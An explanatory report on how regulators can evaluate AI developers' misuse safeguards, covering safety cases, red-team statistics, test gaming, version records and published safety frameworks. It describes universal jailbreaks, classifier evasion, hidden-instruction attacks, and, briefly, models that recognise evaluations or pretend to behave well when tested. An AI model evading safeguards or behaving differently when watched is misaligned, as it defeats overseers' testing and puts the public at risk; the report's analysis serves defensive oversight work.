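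Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, attackers make two requests a day without safeguards, and evading the safeguards adds a full day to each request. Then 60 requests would take 90 days instead of 30, and 20 requests would take 30 days instead of 10.

| | No assistant | Assistant without safeguards | Assistant with safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of success for 15 attempts of 30 days | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
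| Chance of success for 5 attempts of 90 days | 0.5% | 10% | 2% |
| Expected successes a year | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.13 |

Without safeguards, the assistant adds 0.76 successful attacks a year. With them, it adds 0.09, a reduction of about 88%.

If the experts misjudged the attackers' patience and 10 of the 20 attempts last 90 days, the assistant adds 0.16 successes a year, almost twice as many, even though the safeguards and the red team's results are the same. A developer could therefore pass or fail its own threshold because of a guess about how long attackers will keep trying.

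The relative reduction is still about 86%, though, because the change in the attackers raises the risk with and without safeguards by similar proportions. The number of attempts and the damage per success cancel out of the ratio. At least in this example, the model is more useful for judging how much a change in safeguards helped than for judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A regulator could therefore use it to help judge whether a developer has improved its controls, even while doubting the model's estimate of total harm.

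Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They say that some of its assumptions are false but that a developer can choose conservative versions. One is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. Another is that attackers blocked by safeguards keep making the same requests in the same order, though a real attacker might try an easier plan. Choosing the most cautious value everywhere is also a problem, because a model that constantly raises false alarms will burden developers for no benefit.

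### Responding after release

New jailbreaks appear once many more people use a model, so the hypothetical developer follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below T. It keeps the red team working after release, with access to any jailbreaks that circulate online. If the estimate is heading above T, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

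The one-month period was arbitrary, but a simulation then tested whether it was short enough. In the simulation, attackers begin at random times, and on a chosen day someone releases a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets any question answered as if there were no safeguards. In one example run, attackers still needed time to use what they learned, so the risk took three months to cross the threshold, leaving the developer a comfortable margin.

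The margin depends on the inputs, most of all on how long the harm takes. If an attacker could do serious damage within days of a jailbreak, a month would be much too long. Clymer and colleagues leave fast threats as an open problem. This gap matters a good deal for hacking, where an attacker may need only one working exploit, and less for a biological weapon that takes a novice months to make.

The evidence for the monthly deadline is also the weakest in the case, because it is only the developer's written procedure. Most of the other claims have stronger evidence, but few have any from the live system.

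| Claim in the example | Evidence the developer offers | What that evidence concerns | What could strengthen it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The test requests resemble what attackers would ask. | Expert assessment | Design of the test | Requests from real misuse cases |
| The tested safeguards match the live ones. | A comparison of the two set-ups | Design | Logs of the versions and settings in use |
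| Evading the classifiers and refusals takes a long time. | Red-team curves | Effect, under test conditions | The same test on the live service |
| Bans cost attackers time. | A separate test of the identity checks | Effect, under test conditions | Records of banned users who came back |
| The developer will correct problems within a month. | Its written policy | Design | Dated records of earlier corrections |
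| The safeguards will stay in place. | Its written policy, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to remove them | Design | Change logs and tests of the company's security |

Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers practise their response before release. A record of such a drill would be modest evidence that the control operates, and a record of a real correction would be stronger evidence. For example, a developer could cite a correction like Anthropic's replacement of the Fable 5 classifier in under three weeks.

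The last claim in the table also depends on security. Someone who stole the model could run it without the company's classifiers, identity checks or bans. The example covers this in one sentence about outsiders' likely motives and abilities. AI Lab Watch argued in 2025 that companies weren't seriously planning for good protection against theft. A developer would need a separate argument, backed by evidence, that attackers can't steal the model.

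One part of the example shows a good way to handle defeaters. The developer claims that the assistant behaves the same in tests as in use, then lists ways this could be false and gives a reason for dismissing each. For instance, someone might have planted hidden behaviour in the training data, or the model might be pretending to be well behaved while being tested. The developer dismisses the second possibility partly because language models didn't seem able to pretend reliably enough to pass safety testing. That judgement was about the models of early 2025, so a developer would have to defend it again for each new model.

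### The UK institute's five steps

AISI staff helped write the example, and it follows the five steps in UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which the institute published in February 2025. The developer should:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers, and on what assumptions. "Users are not allowed to carry out cyberattacks" is a rule for users. The requirement for the developer is that the safeguards prevent users from doing so.
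2. Describe the safeguards it plans to use.
3. Gather evidence that they are sufficient, with third parties either collecting it or assessing what the developer collected.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim, and share that justification with outsiders who can criticise it.

The first two steps produce evidence of design. The third mostly produces evidence of effect, since the institute's examples are red teaming, tests on existing prompt sets, and automated attacks. The fourth produces only a plan, which becomes evidence of a sustained control once the developer has carried out some of the reassessments and kept the results. None of the institute's examples would necessarily show that a safeguard is running on all live traffic, so a regulator should also ask for logs.

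In the second step, AISI distinguishes three kinds of safeguards. *System safeguards* stop a user from getting harmful help, *access safeguards* keep dangerous users out, and *maintenance safeguards* keep the other measures effective. Naming maintenance separately is useful because a developer that has to list its maintenance safeguards would find it harder to treat jailbreak patching as an optional expense, as TD Bank did with updates to its alert rules.

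The principles don't define what counts as sufficient. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between companies. It recommends reporting on each major way of using a model, because a company may apply different safeguards on different platforms, as OpenAI does with its monitor for GPT-6 Astra. It also notes that current tests concentrate on model-level safeguards and leave much of the access control and later monitoring unexamined.

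A working group at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, is developing ways to compare biological tests across organisations. *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) distinguishes what a test examines from what its findings can establish. A test might examine the bare model, the configured product, the safeguards, or how much better people do with AI help. For example, a developer that finds the bare model dangerous has learned why it needs safeguards, but not how well they work.

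### How a safety case becomes another statement

On September 2, 2006, a British reconnaissance aircraft, the Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The Nimrod had a safety case, which had been completed the year before.

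Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review of the Nimrod loss, said in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the aircraft's safety case left 40% of the risks open or poorly mitigated, including the fatal one. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

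The Nimrod safety case took almost four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. But the people working on it widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they were collecting documents to support a conclusion they already held. The Nimrod had repeatedly leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and people had come to see the leaks as normal. Anyone who read the list of open risks as well as the conclusion would have seen that the work was unfinished.

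An AI developer could fall into the same habit much sooner. After a few releases without a disaster, staff may start to treat the next model's safety case as paperwork, even though the model is more capable and some of its safeguards are new. OpenAI rightly cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, but a company can publish that caution and still fall into the habit.

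Haddon-Cave also found that auditors of military safety cases tended to check the process rather than the substance. A former railway inspector had made the same complaint at an earlier inquiry into a rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, saying that audits tended to "chase paper trails" without checking what was happening on the ground. An auditor of an AI safety case could easily confirm that the developer ran a red-team exercise, held a review meeting and obtained every signature without learning whether the testers were any good.

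Diagrams can make things worse. In Goal Structuring Notation, the top box normally contains the claim that the system is safe, so the author starts with the answer and then looks for support. Haddon-Cave had seen such diagrams several yards long. He recommended short documents that ordinary staff could understand, and wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence later considered and rejected risk cases.

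Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, and he didn't want to abolish them. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his review's conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He made that judgement with hindsight, but this was the sort of danger a competent engineer could have found by looking at the pipe and the leak records.

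The example by Clymer and colleagues has some of the same weaknesses. In four places, the only evidence listed for a claim is "expert assessment". This is reasonable in a paper about a hypothetical developer, because there are no real assessments to attach. In a real safety case, a regulator would need to know who the experts were, what they read, how far they disagreed and whether the developer employed them, because without those details "expert assessment" shows only that the developer is satisfied.

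### The 2026 critique and what could fix the problem

Feakins and colleagues argue more broadly that frontier AI researchers mostly use safety cases to justify a finished model at release, while safety engineers build a case from the start of development until the system's retirement. They point out that engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions made throughout its design, not just because it passed its tests. An AI developer should similarly be able to show what it did early on, such as filtering weapons-related material out of the training data. They warn that a case begun only at release could become "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision somebody has already made.

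This criticism is partly unfair to the misuse example, in which the red team keeps testing for as long as the model is in use, but it is right about the earlier stages, because the hypothetical developer explains almost nothing about how it built the model. The comparison with aircraft also has limits. Engineers understand fairly well why an engine part cracks, so a record of good design decisions is strong evidence about the engine, but nobody can predict from a training recipe how well a model will resist a new jailbreak. The sample argument by Feakins and colleagues leaves the measured benefit of its controls as "X%", and a developer would have to find the actual figures by testing.

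A history of decisions still helps a regulator tell whether a developer changed anything. A dated record might show that the developer noticed a weakness in March, chose a fix in April and deployed it in May. Test results from June couldn't show that sequence on their own.

Feakins and colleagues recommend borrowing the *hazard log*, a running list of dangers and the actions to deal with each. They also want developers to document the *residual risk*, which is the risk that remains after the controls, and to name the person who decides whether to accept it. For misuse safeguards, the log could include every jailbreak that worked, when the developer learned of it, what fixed it and whether a later test confirmed the fix. The log would then hold the evidence against the top claim in the same file as the evidence for it. If the Nimrod team had kept the fuel leaks in front of the people signing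 the case, those people would have found it much harder to believe that the aircraft was "safe anyway".

Someone also has to look for evidence that isn't in the log. Haddon-Cave repeats a warning from the safety engineer Tim Kelly that writing a safety case and attacking its assumptions take different skills, and that the second set is too often missing. AISI's advice to share the justification with third parties serves the same purpose. But hiring an outsider isn't enough. The Nimrod team had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, and the case still missed the main dangers. A challenger needs access to the system, time to test it, and a way to report objections that the safety case's writers can't remove.

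Independence still allows insiders to write the case. Haddon-Cave blamed much of the trouble on consultants who had little practical knowledge of the aircraft, and wanted the people who fly and maintain it to play a major part. At an AI company, that would mean the engineers who tune the classifiers and the staff who read flagged conversations, because they know where the safeguards fail. An outside challenger should be able to question them without a manager present, as FATF's assessors try to do with banks.

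The case also has to change when the system does. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* mentions new jailbreaks, new routes to harm, and changes outside AI that make an attack easier. A developer could specify in advance which events reopen the case: a new model version, a change to a classifier's threshold, a new product that uses the model, or a jailbreak that takes testers much less time than the last one. Each event would affect particular claims, so the developer wouldn't have to rewrite the whole case. If it added a new interface, for example, it would need to show again that the tested safeguards match the live ones. Until then, the top claim wouldn't cover people who used that interface.

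## How much a test or a statement proves

A safety case can cite a signed policy beside the records of a thousand attacks, and a regulator needs some way to judge how much each is worth. One measure is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more often the evidence appears when a developer has changed its controls than when it hasn't. If both kinds of developer would produce the evidence equally often, the ratio is 1 and the evidence doesn't help to tell them apart. The regulator multiplies:

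odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio.

Suppose 95% of developers that fix a control announce that they take the risk seriously, and so do 80% of developers that fix nothing. Suppose also that 90% of fixed controls and 10% of unfixed ones pass a certain test. These percentages are hypothetical and serve only to show the arithmetic.

| Evidence | Changed controls (assumed) | Changed nothing (assumed) | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a change, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
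| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Makes the statement | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 54% | 23% |
| Makes no statement | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 20% | 6% |
| Passes the test | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% | 69% |
| Fails the test | 10% | 90% | 0.11 | 10% | 3% |

About 13 such statements would be as strong as one passed test if each added independent evidence, but the same staff would probably write them all. Silence is more informative than such a statement, because few developers that had made a repair would fail to announce it. For a firm with TD Bank's history of unfinished repairs, a 20% starting chance of real change might be generous, and even from 20%, a pass would leave a 31% chance that nothing had changed.

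The real percentages are hard to find. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends trying the test on a *positive control*, a reference model known to be able to produce the harmful output. For a safeguard, the obvious reference is the same system with the safeguard switched off. Kaur says that developers routinely build such reference models, but almost none report how often their tests detect the models' ability to produce the harmful output.

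A high attack success rate doesn't by itself make a red team's failure reassuring. The regulator also needs to know how often the team breaks acceptable systems. If a red team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure to break a new system is 9 times as likely if the system is acceptable as if it is unsafe. If it breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones, its failure is only 1.5 times as likely. Five separate failures by the second team would together be about 7.6 times as likely, which is still weaker evidence than one failure by the first team.

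The ratio a regulator should demand depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. If trusting a broken control would be 100 times as harmful as needlessly delaying a sound one, a regulator that starts from even odds needs a ratio of at least 100. Two independent passes of the test in the table give a ratio of 81, so the regulator would need three passes.

### What a clean test can rule out

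Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get past a safeguard and all of them fail. If the true bypass rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or about 5%. The testers can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the rate, but they can't conclude that it is zero. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact counts: 29 clean trials for a bound of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

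Kaur applied this to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts. A clean run is strong evidence for a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1%, favouring it by about 14 to 1. It favours 0.05% over 0.1% by only about 1.3 to 1, hardly better than the press statement. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would still get a clean run 59% of the time. Public prompt sets are therefore nearly useless for testing for very rare failures, though they are useful for common ones.

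Even when the calculation is correct, a safeguard can pass a test with a true failure rate above the certified limit, and *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that regulators must explicitly allow for that chance. At 95% confidence, a safeguard exactly at the limit passes one time in 20. A developer that could privately repeat the test 14 times would have a better than even chance of getting at least one pass to publish.

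A failure rate of "0%" reported on its own can't be used for any of these calculations. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that without the number of trials and a rounding rule, the figure doesn't even show that there were no failures. Zero failures in 20 trials is still compatible with a true failure rate of almost 14%.

The trials also have to be independent. Test writers often make many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction for this:

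effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of prompts, m is the number made from each template, and ρ measures how alike the results within a template are. With ten prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, 300 prompts are worth about 158, and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 1.9%.

How much a test proves also depends on whether its results count prompts or responses. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts had led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But the model had answered each prompt five times, and Anthropic didn't publish how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. As Kaur notes, nobody outside the company can therefore calculate the rate per response, which matters more to users because they receive individual responses.

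### Comparing results before and after a change

Suppose testers get past a safeguard 12 times in 200 attempts before a change and 4 times in 200 after it. The developer could truthfully announce that it had cut bypasses by two-thirds. The bypass rate fell from 6% to 2%, an improvement of 4 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.06 × 0.94/200 + 0.02 × 0.98/200) ≈ 0.0195,

or 1.95 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 7.8 points. The safeguard probably improved, but the gain could be almost nothing or nearly double the headline figure. Some more cautious methods don't quite rule out zero.

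The samples are too small. Even if the true rates were 6% and 2%, tests of this size would produce an interval above zero only about half the time. Around 370 attempts on each version would raise that to 80%. Kaur calculates that a developer would need about 4,670 prompts for each version to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% equally reliably.

*R-BED* proposes a stricter comparison that divides the upper bound on failures with the control on by the lower bound with it off. In this example that is about 4.5% divided by 3.5%, or 1.3, so the new safeguard might be worse than the old one. This standard assumes that chance made the control look better than it is in both tests, which is unlikely, but a developer that meets it has a strong claim.

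Either comparison is valid only if the tests are otherwise identical. If the developer releases a new model at the same time, nobody can tell which change reduced the bypasses. The choice of attacks can also bias the result. OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts for GPT-6 Astra using attacker models told to defeat earlier GPT models. The earlier GPT models would therefore do badly on these prompts even if Astra were no better in general. OpenAI discloses this, and it took half of the prompts from an attacker that it hadn't used to generate training data. A fairer comparison would give testers equal time to develop attacks against each version.

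### From detection to a stopped attack

A developer might report that its classifier detects 95% of dangerous conversations. Suppose staff review 80% of those, and act in time on 50% of the ones they review. As with the steps from a bank's report to a confiscation, the rates multiply, so the share of attacks that the developer stops is

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.38,

or 38%. Raising detection to 99% would only lift this to about 40%. Acting on 90% of the reviewed cases would lift it to 68%.

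Banks can also detect a problem and fail to act on it in time. *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes a bank whose software raised alerts about a newly sanctioned person, but transactions went through before anyone restricted the accounts. Analysts at another bank skipped the required escalation because they were under pressure to meet internal targets. The FCA also found that over a quarter of firms took three to five days to close alerts on names.

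Multiplying the percentages gives an exact result only if each one describes the cases that reached that step. If the three figures came from separate audits of all dangerous conversations, the share stopped could be anywhere from 25% to 50%, depending on how much the failures overlapped.

Developers can also overstate protection by multiplying the miss rates of separate classifiers. If two classifiers each miss 10% of attacks, as many as 10% could get past both under the bound in *R-BED*, which makes no assumption about overlap. Multiplying the rates gives 1%, but that is correct only if the misses are independent. Wording that disguises a request from one classifier may well disguise it from the other, so testers need to attack both together.

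### Attackers who learn from each attempt

The sample-size calculations assume that each attempt, like a coin toss, has no effect on the next. An attacker who reads each refusal and adjusts the next prompt breaks that assumption. After 300 failures, the attacker may find a wording that works nearly every time, and thousands of people can copy it once it is online. The 300 failures therefore don't show that later attempts will succeed at most 1% of the time.

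Kaur deals with this by changing what counts as a trial. An expert who sends 100 prompts, choosing each in light of the last answer, has run one trial. For another trial, a different tester has to start from scratch without the first one's notes. By this rule, a developer would need 29 trials, with the tester failing in every one, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in ten such trials would succeed.

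OpenAI reports some results in a way that accounts for attackers who keep trying. Gray Swan, which tests AI systems' resistance to attack, tried to redirect Astra with malicious instructions hidden in material the model would read. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate test, in which attackers adapt over several turns, OpenAI counts Astra as successful only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed. Both measures are more useful than an average per attempt, although 15 is a small number of attempts.

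### Tests that firms can prepare for

Passing a test is strong evidence that a control was fixed only if unfixed controls usually fail the test. Suppose 90% of fixed controls pass, and preparing for the test raises the pass rate of unfixed controls from 10% to 60%. The likelihood ratio then falls from 9 to 1.5, so a pass raises a 50% probability that the control was fixed to only 60%, instead of 90%. All ways of gaming a test have roughly this effect.

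The simplest problem with a test is advance notice. The FCA tests sanctions screening with a synthetic dataset, which firms load into their own systems, according to the trade association UK Finance. The firms therefore know that a test is under way. In these tests, 90% of alerts for exact names identified the right party, but only 75% did when the names had small changes, such as a different spelling. Results improved during the programme, which could mean that screening got better or that firms had learned what the tests contained.

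Even so, an announced test can find faults in a control and show that a firm doesn't understand it. In these tests, some systems ignored one-word names by default, others failed on very long names, and several firms had to ask their software supplier why.

Unannounced tests give a firm no chance to prepare. *Global Shell Games* reports something close to one. Researchers posed as customers, and many firms answered them with a carelessness that few would have shown an inspector. An AI regulator could similarly open ordinary accounts and send test requests through them, with rules agreed beforehand for handling any dangerous answers.

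A test needs to be hidden from the model as well as from staff. System cards from 2026, such as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, report that models increasingly recognise evaluations. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, passing is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) therefore defines a well-designed evaluation as one that the AI can't distinguish from deployment. Testers can get closer to this by building scenarios from records of real sessions, though Anthropic's two measures of whether a model can tell the difference gave conflicting results on how well that works.

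### Choosing the metric and the attacks

A developer can also measure a control in several ways and publish the best result. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for Astra gave evaluation scores as "the maximum at any effort", meaning the highest score the model got at any reasoning setting. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told the magazine that the system card didn't always properly explain how OpenAI had run the evaluations.

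Reporting the highest score doesn't always make a model look safer. In its tests of Sonnet 5's biological capabilities, Anthropic reported the highest score from several versions of the model, which is the cautious choice when a high score means more danger. When testing a safeguard, the cautious choice is to report the worst result.

Medical researchers limit this problem by registering a trial's methods before they see any results. Kaur wants AI developers to do the same and to publish the exact number of trials and failures. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both numbers. Registration would also expose a developer that ran 14 tests and published one, if it had to register every run.

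Registration doesn't help much if the developer chooses attacks that it already knows how to stop. Testers who choose their own methods are a better check. For example, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026 (SecureBio, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*). With the biological classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused test requests about evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused all of them.

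Variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the weak layer. The repair is less certain than the perfect score suggests, because OpenAI already knew which task had caused the problem. Refusals on new requests would be better evidence that the model had learned to avoid the whole category.

Fresh requests are useful only while they stay secret. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that the more test material is public, the harder it is to establish that a developer hasn't trained its model on that material. The benchmark's designers favour publishing overall results and giving authorised reviewers controlled access to the details. This protects the test, but the public has to trust the reviewers.

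### More reports, less information

Banks that over-report suspicious activity for fear of punishment raise the number of reports without improving the control. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) analyses this problem with a formal model. In the United States, suspicious activity reports rose from 4.3 million in fiscal year 2022 to 4.8 million in 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That year, 11.7% of new IRS criminal investigations began with a filing under the Bank Secrecy Act, but 88.6% had a main subject with at least one such filing. The filings seem to support many more investigations than they start, and a rising total doesn't show whether they have become more useful for either purpose.

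US regulators issued guidance in October 2025 to help banks cut unnecessary reports, as JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* explains.

More reports can still be a good sign. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks that supervisors inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they didn't inspect. The inspected banks later filed more reports, mainly when the inspection had led to formal action, and the increase included high-quality reports. So a regulator can't tell from a rise in account bans alone whether an AI developer has made progress or is padding its numbers.

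A tester can measure detection directly with *seeded cases*, which are known examples planted among ordinary ones. If a developer's reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted misuse conversations, the estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 78% to 97%. The tester can also count how many of the planted cases led to action. The FCA's sanctions tests work partly this way. For money laundering, the FCA (2026) has worked on a synthetic dataset with laundering patterns hidden in it. Its project report lists changes in criminal behaviour as a risk. This is the main weakness of seeding, because testers can only plant patterns that somebody already knows.

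### Testing the wrong version

A developer can pass a test honestly and then release a different version. To make this easier to detect, a version record should identify the model, the classifiers and their thresholds, the interface, and the date of the test, so that an inspector can compare them with what is running. Anthropic states that, unless it specifies otherwise, it tested the final version of Sonnet 5 with safeguards on. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first released.

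Dated records also help catch honest mistakes. On September 22, nineteen days after publishing the Astra system card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the test. The change log shows the correction to anyone who relied on the earlier figures. A record can't prove that the developer entered the right version, though, so an inspector still has to check some entries against the live system.

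A regulator with a version record can also give each result an expiry date. There is little direct evidence on how well expiry dates work, but SecureBio found a good reason to have them. Earlier pre-release versions of GPT-6 Astra refused screening-evasion requests even without the classifiers, while the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused them. A regulator relying on the older result would have been wrong about that variant within a few months.

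When a change reopens a safety case, the test results it affects should expire. Results also need a time limit, because attackers keep learning. The first limit will be partly a guess. A regulator could start with three months, repeat the test with some new attacks each time the results expire, and allow longer for controls whose results hardly change.

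## What developers publish about their controls

Outsiders without legal powers can't demand a developer's version records or raw test counts, so they rely on the documents it publishes. Regulators usually start with these too. Laws in California and the EU now require some of these documents, but developers still decide most of what goes into them.

| Document | What it can support | What it usually leaves open |
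| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | The developer acknowledges a risk and has designed a response. | Whether anyone built the control |
| System card | The model or its safeguards did well in particular tests. | Later versions and other products |
| Risk report | The developer describes controls in use and judges the remaining risk. | Places the developer forgot to look |
| Safeguard report | The control resisted the attacks that testers tried. | Whether the control runs everywhere |
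| Bug bounty | The control resisted people paid to break it. | How many skilled people tried, and for how long |
| Incident report | A control caught something, or failed and got a repair. | Incidents that nobody noticed |

Only a series of dated documents can show that a control has lasted. Incident reports are useful because a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing failure. Accounts of misuse that the company caught need more care. Anthropic published one in September 2026 covering misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, according to WDBO, a Florida radio station. The account includes attempts to use the company's models for research that could have led to biological weapons. These cases are evidence that Anthropic's monitoring sometimes works, but they don't show how much misuse it misses.

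### What the frameworks promise now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than "hard commitments".

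Anthropic must publish Risk Reports every three to six months. The most useful promise for judging controls is that Anthropic will either keep its practice in line with the safeguards described in these reports or report noteworthy changes. A regulator can therefore compare successive reports and ask about anything that disappeared. Anthropic also commissions a third-party review about once a year, but the reviewer checks "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", which is closer to what FATF calls technical compliance than to effectiveness.

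OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is dated April 15, 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit the new laws. Anthropic also has a separate document for legal compliance. A regulator should check which of a company's documents contains a promise, since the most detailed one may not be the one with legal force.

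Google DeepMind has published a third version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It covers harmful manipulation and the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions, along with more familiar dangers such as cyberattacks. But Google DeepMind has weakened some of the framework's earlier wording.

### Scoring the promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the non-profit SaferAI, scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the practice, 50% for a moderately detailed commitment with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Commitments worded as "we may consider" score lower than those worded as "we will".

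The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so the low scores aren't just a result of comparing a young industry with nuclear power.

The gap was widest in governance, where the median score was 20% and the best available provisions would earn 75%. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on internal audit. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest on checking whether safeguards stay effective, at 43%, while six companies scored 10% or less.

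These scores measure what companies commit to, not what they do. A company that scores zero on internal audit has made no commitment to it in its framework, but might still have excellent auditors. Equally, a company can get credit for a commitment it doesn't keep. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. The scores also reflect whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. TD Bank's compliance programme looked adequate on paper, so the bank might have done quite well on a test like this.

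There are smaller reasons for caution about the scores. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%. One researcher made the initial scores for three of the four areas, another did so for governance, and two others reviewed them. This is a weaker check than having two people score everything separately, but SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 scores. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since rewritten.

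The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on more than their promises. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, collected evidence up to June 3, 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. It also surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades.

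| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute | Risk assessment grade | Overall grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | D | D- | F |

The risk assessment grade covers tests that companies have carried out, so it is closer to practice than the framework grade. Google DeepMind's framework scored far below OpenAI's in SaferAI's study, but the two companies got the same grade for risk assessment, so a weaker framework doesn't always mean weaker testing.

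The two framework columns aren't quite independent confirmation of each other, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence. The institute's own panel did only the grading. The institute also keeps the individual experts' grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

The panel's most relevant criticism is that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. The index can't substitute for such a review. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful, and that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor safety work. A company that has good controls but publishes little could easily get a worse grade than it deserves.

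### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

Anthropic's protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons have an unusually long public record. The company calls them AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It activated them for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. That uncertainty was enough to require stronger safeguards under the company's policy at the time.

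The policy required Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model, a phrase open to many interpretations. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic interpreted this as putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. It assumed that an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it considered the main danger to be a universal jailbreak, which works across many questions. Anthropic acknowledged that others could read the requirement more strictly. The company wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged its own compliance, but publishing its interpretation allows others to challenge it.

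Anthropic's main safeguard is a set of classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time. Slower classifiers look for jailbreaks afterwards. Anthropic also vets the users it exempts from blocking, pays outside firms to watch black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys, and says it can often adjust the classifiers within one to ten days.

Anthropic's best numbers came from a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 testers who got past the classifiers on the first question, four completed all eight. Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and that they averaged 50. A safety case for misuse safeguards needs this sort of evidence.

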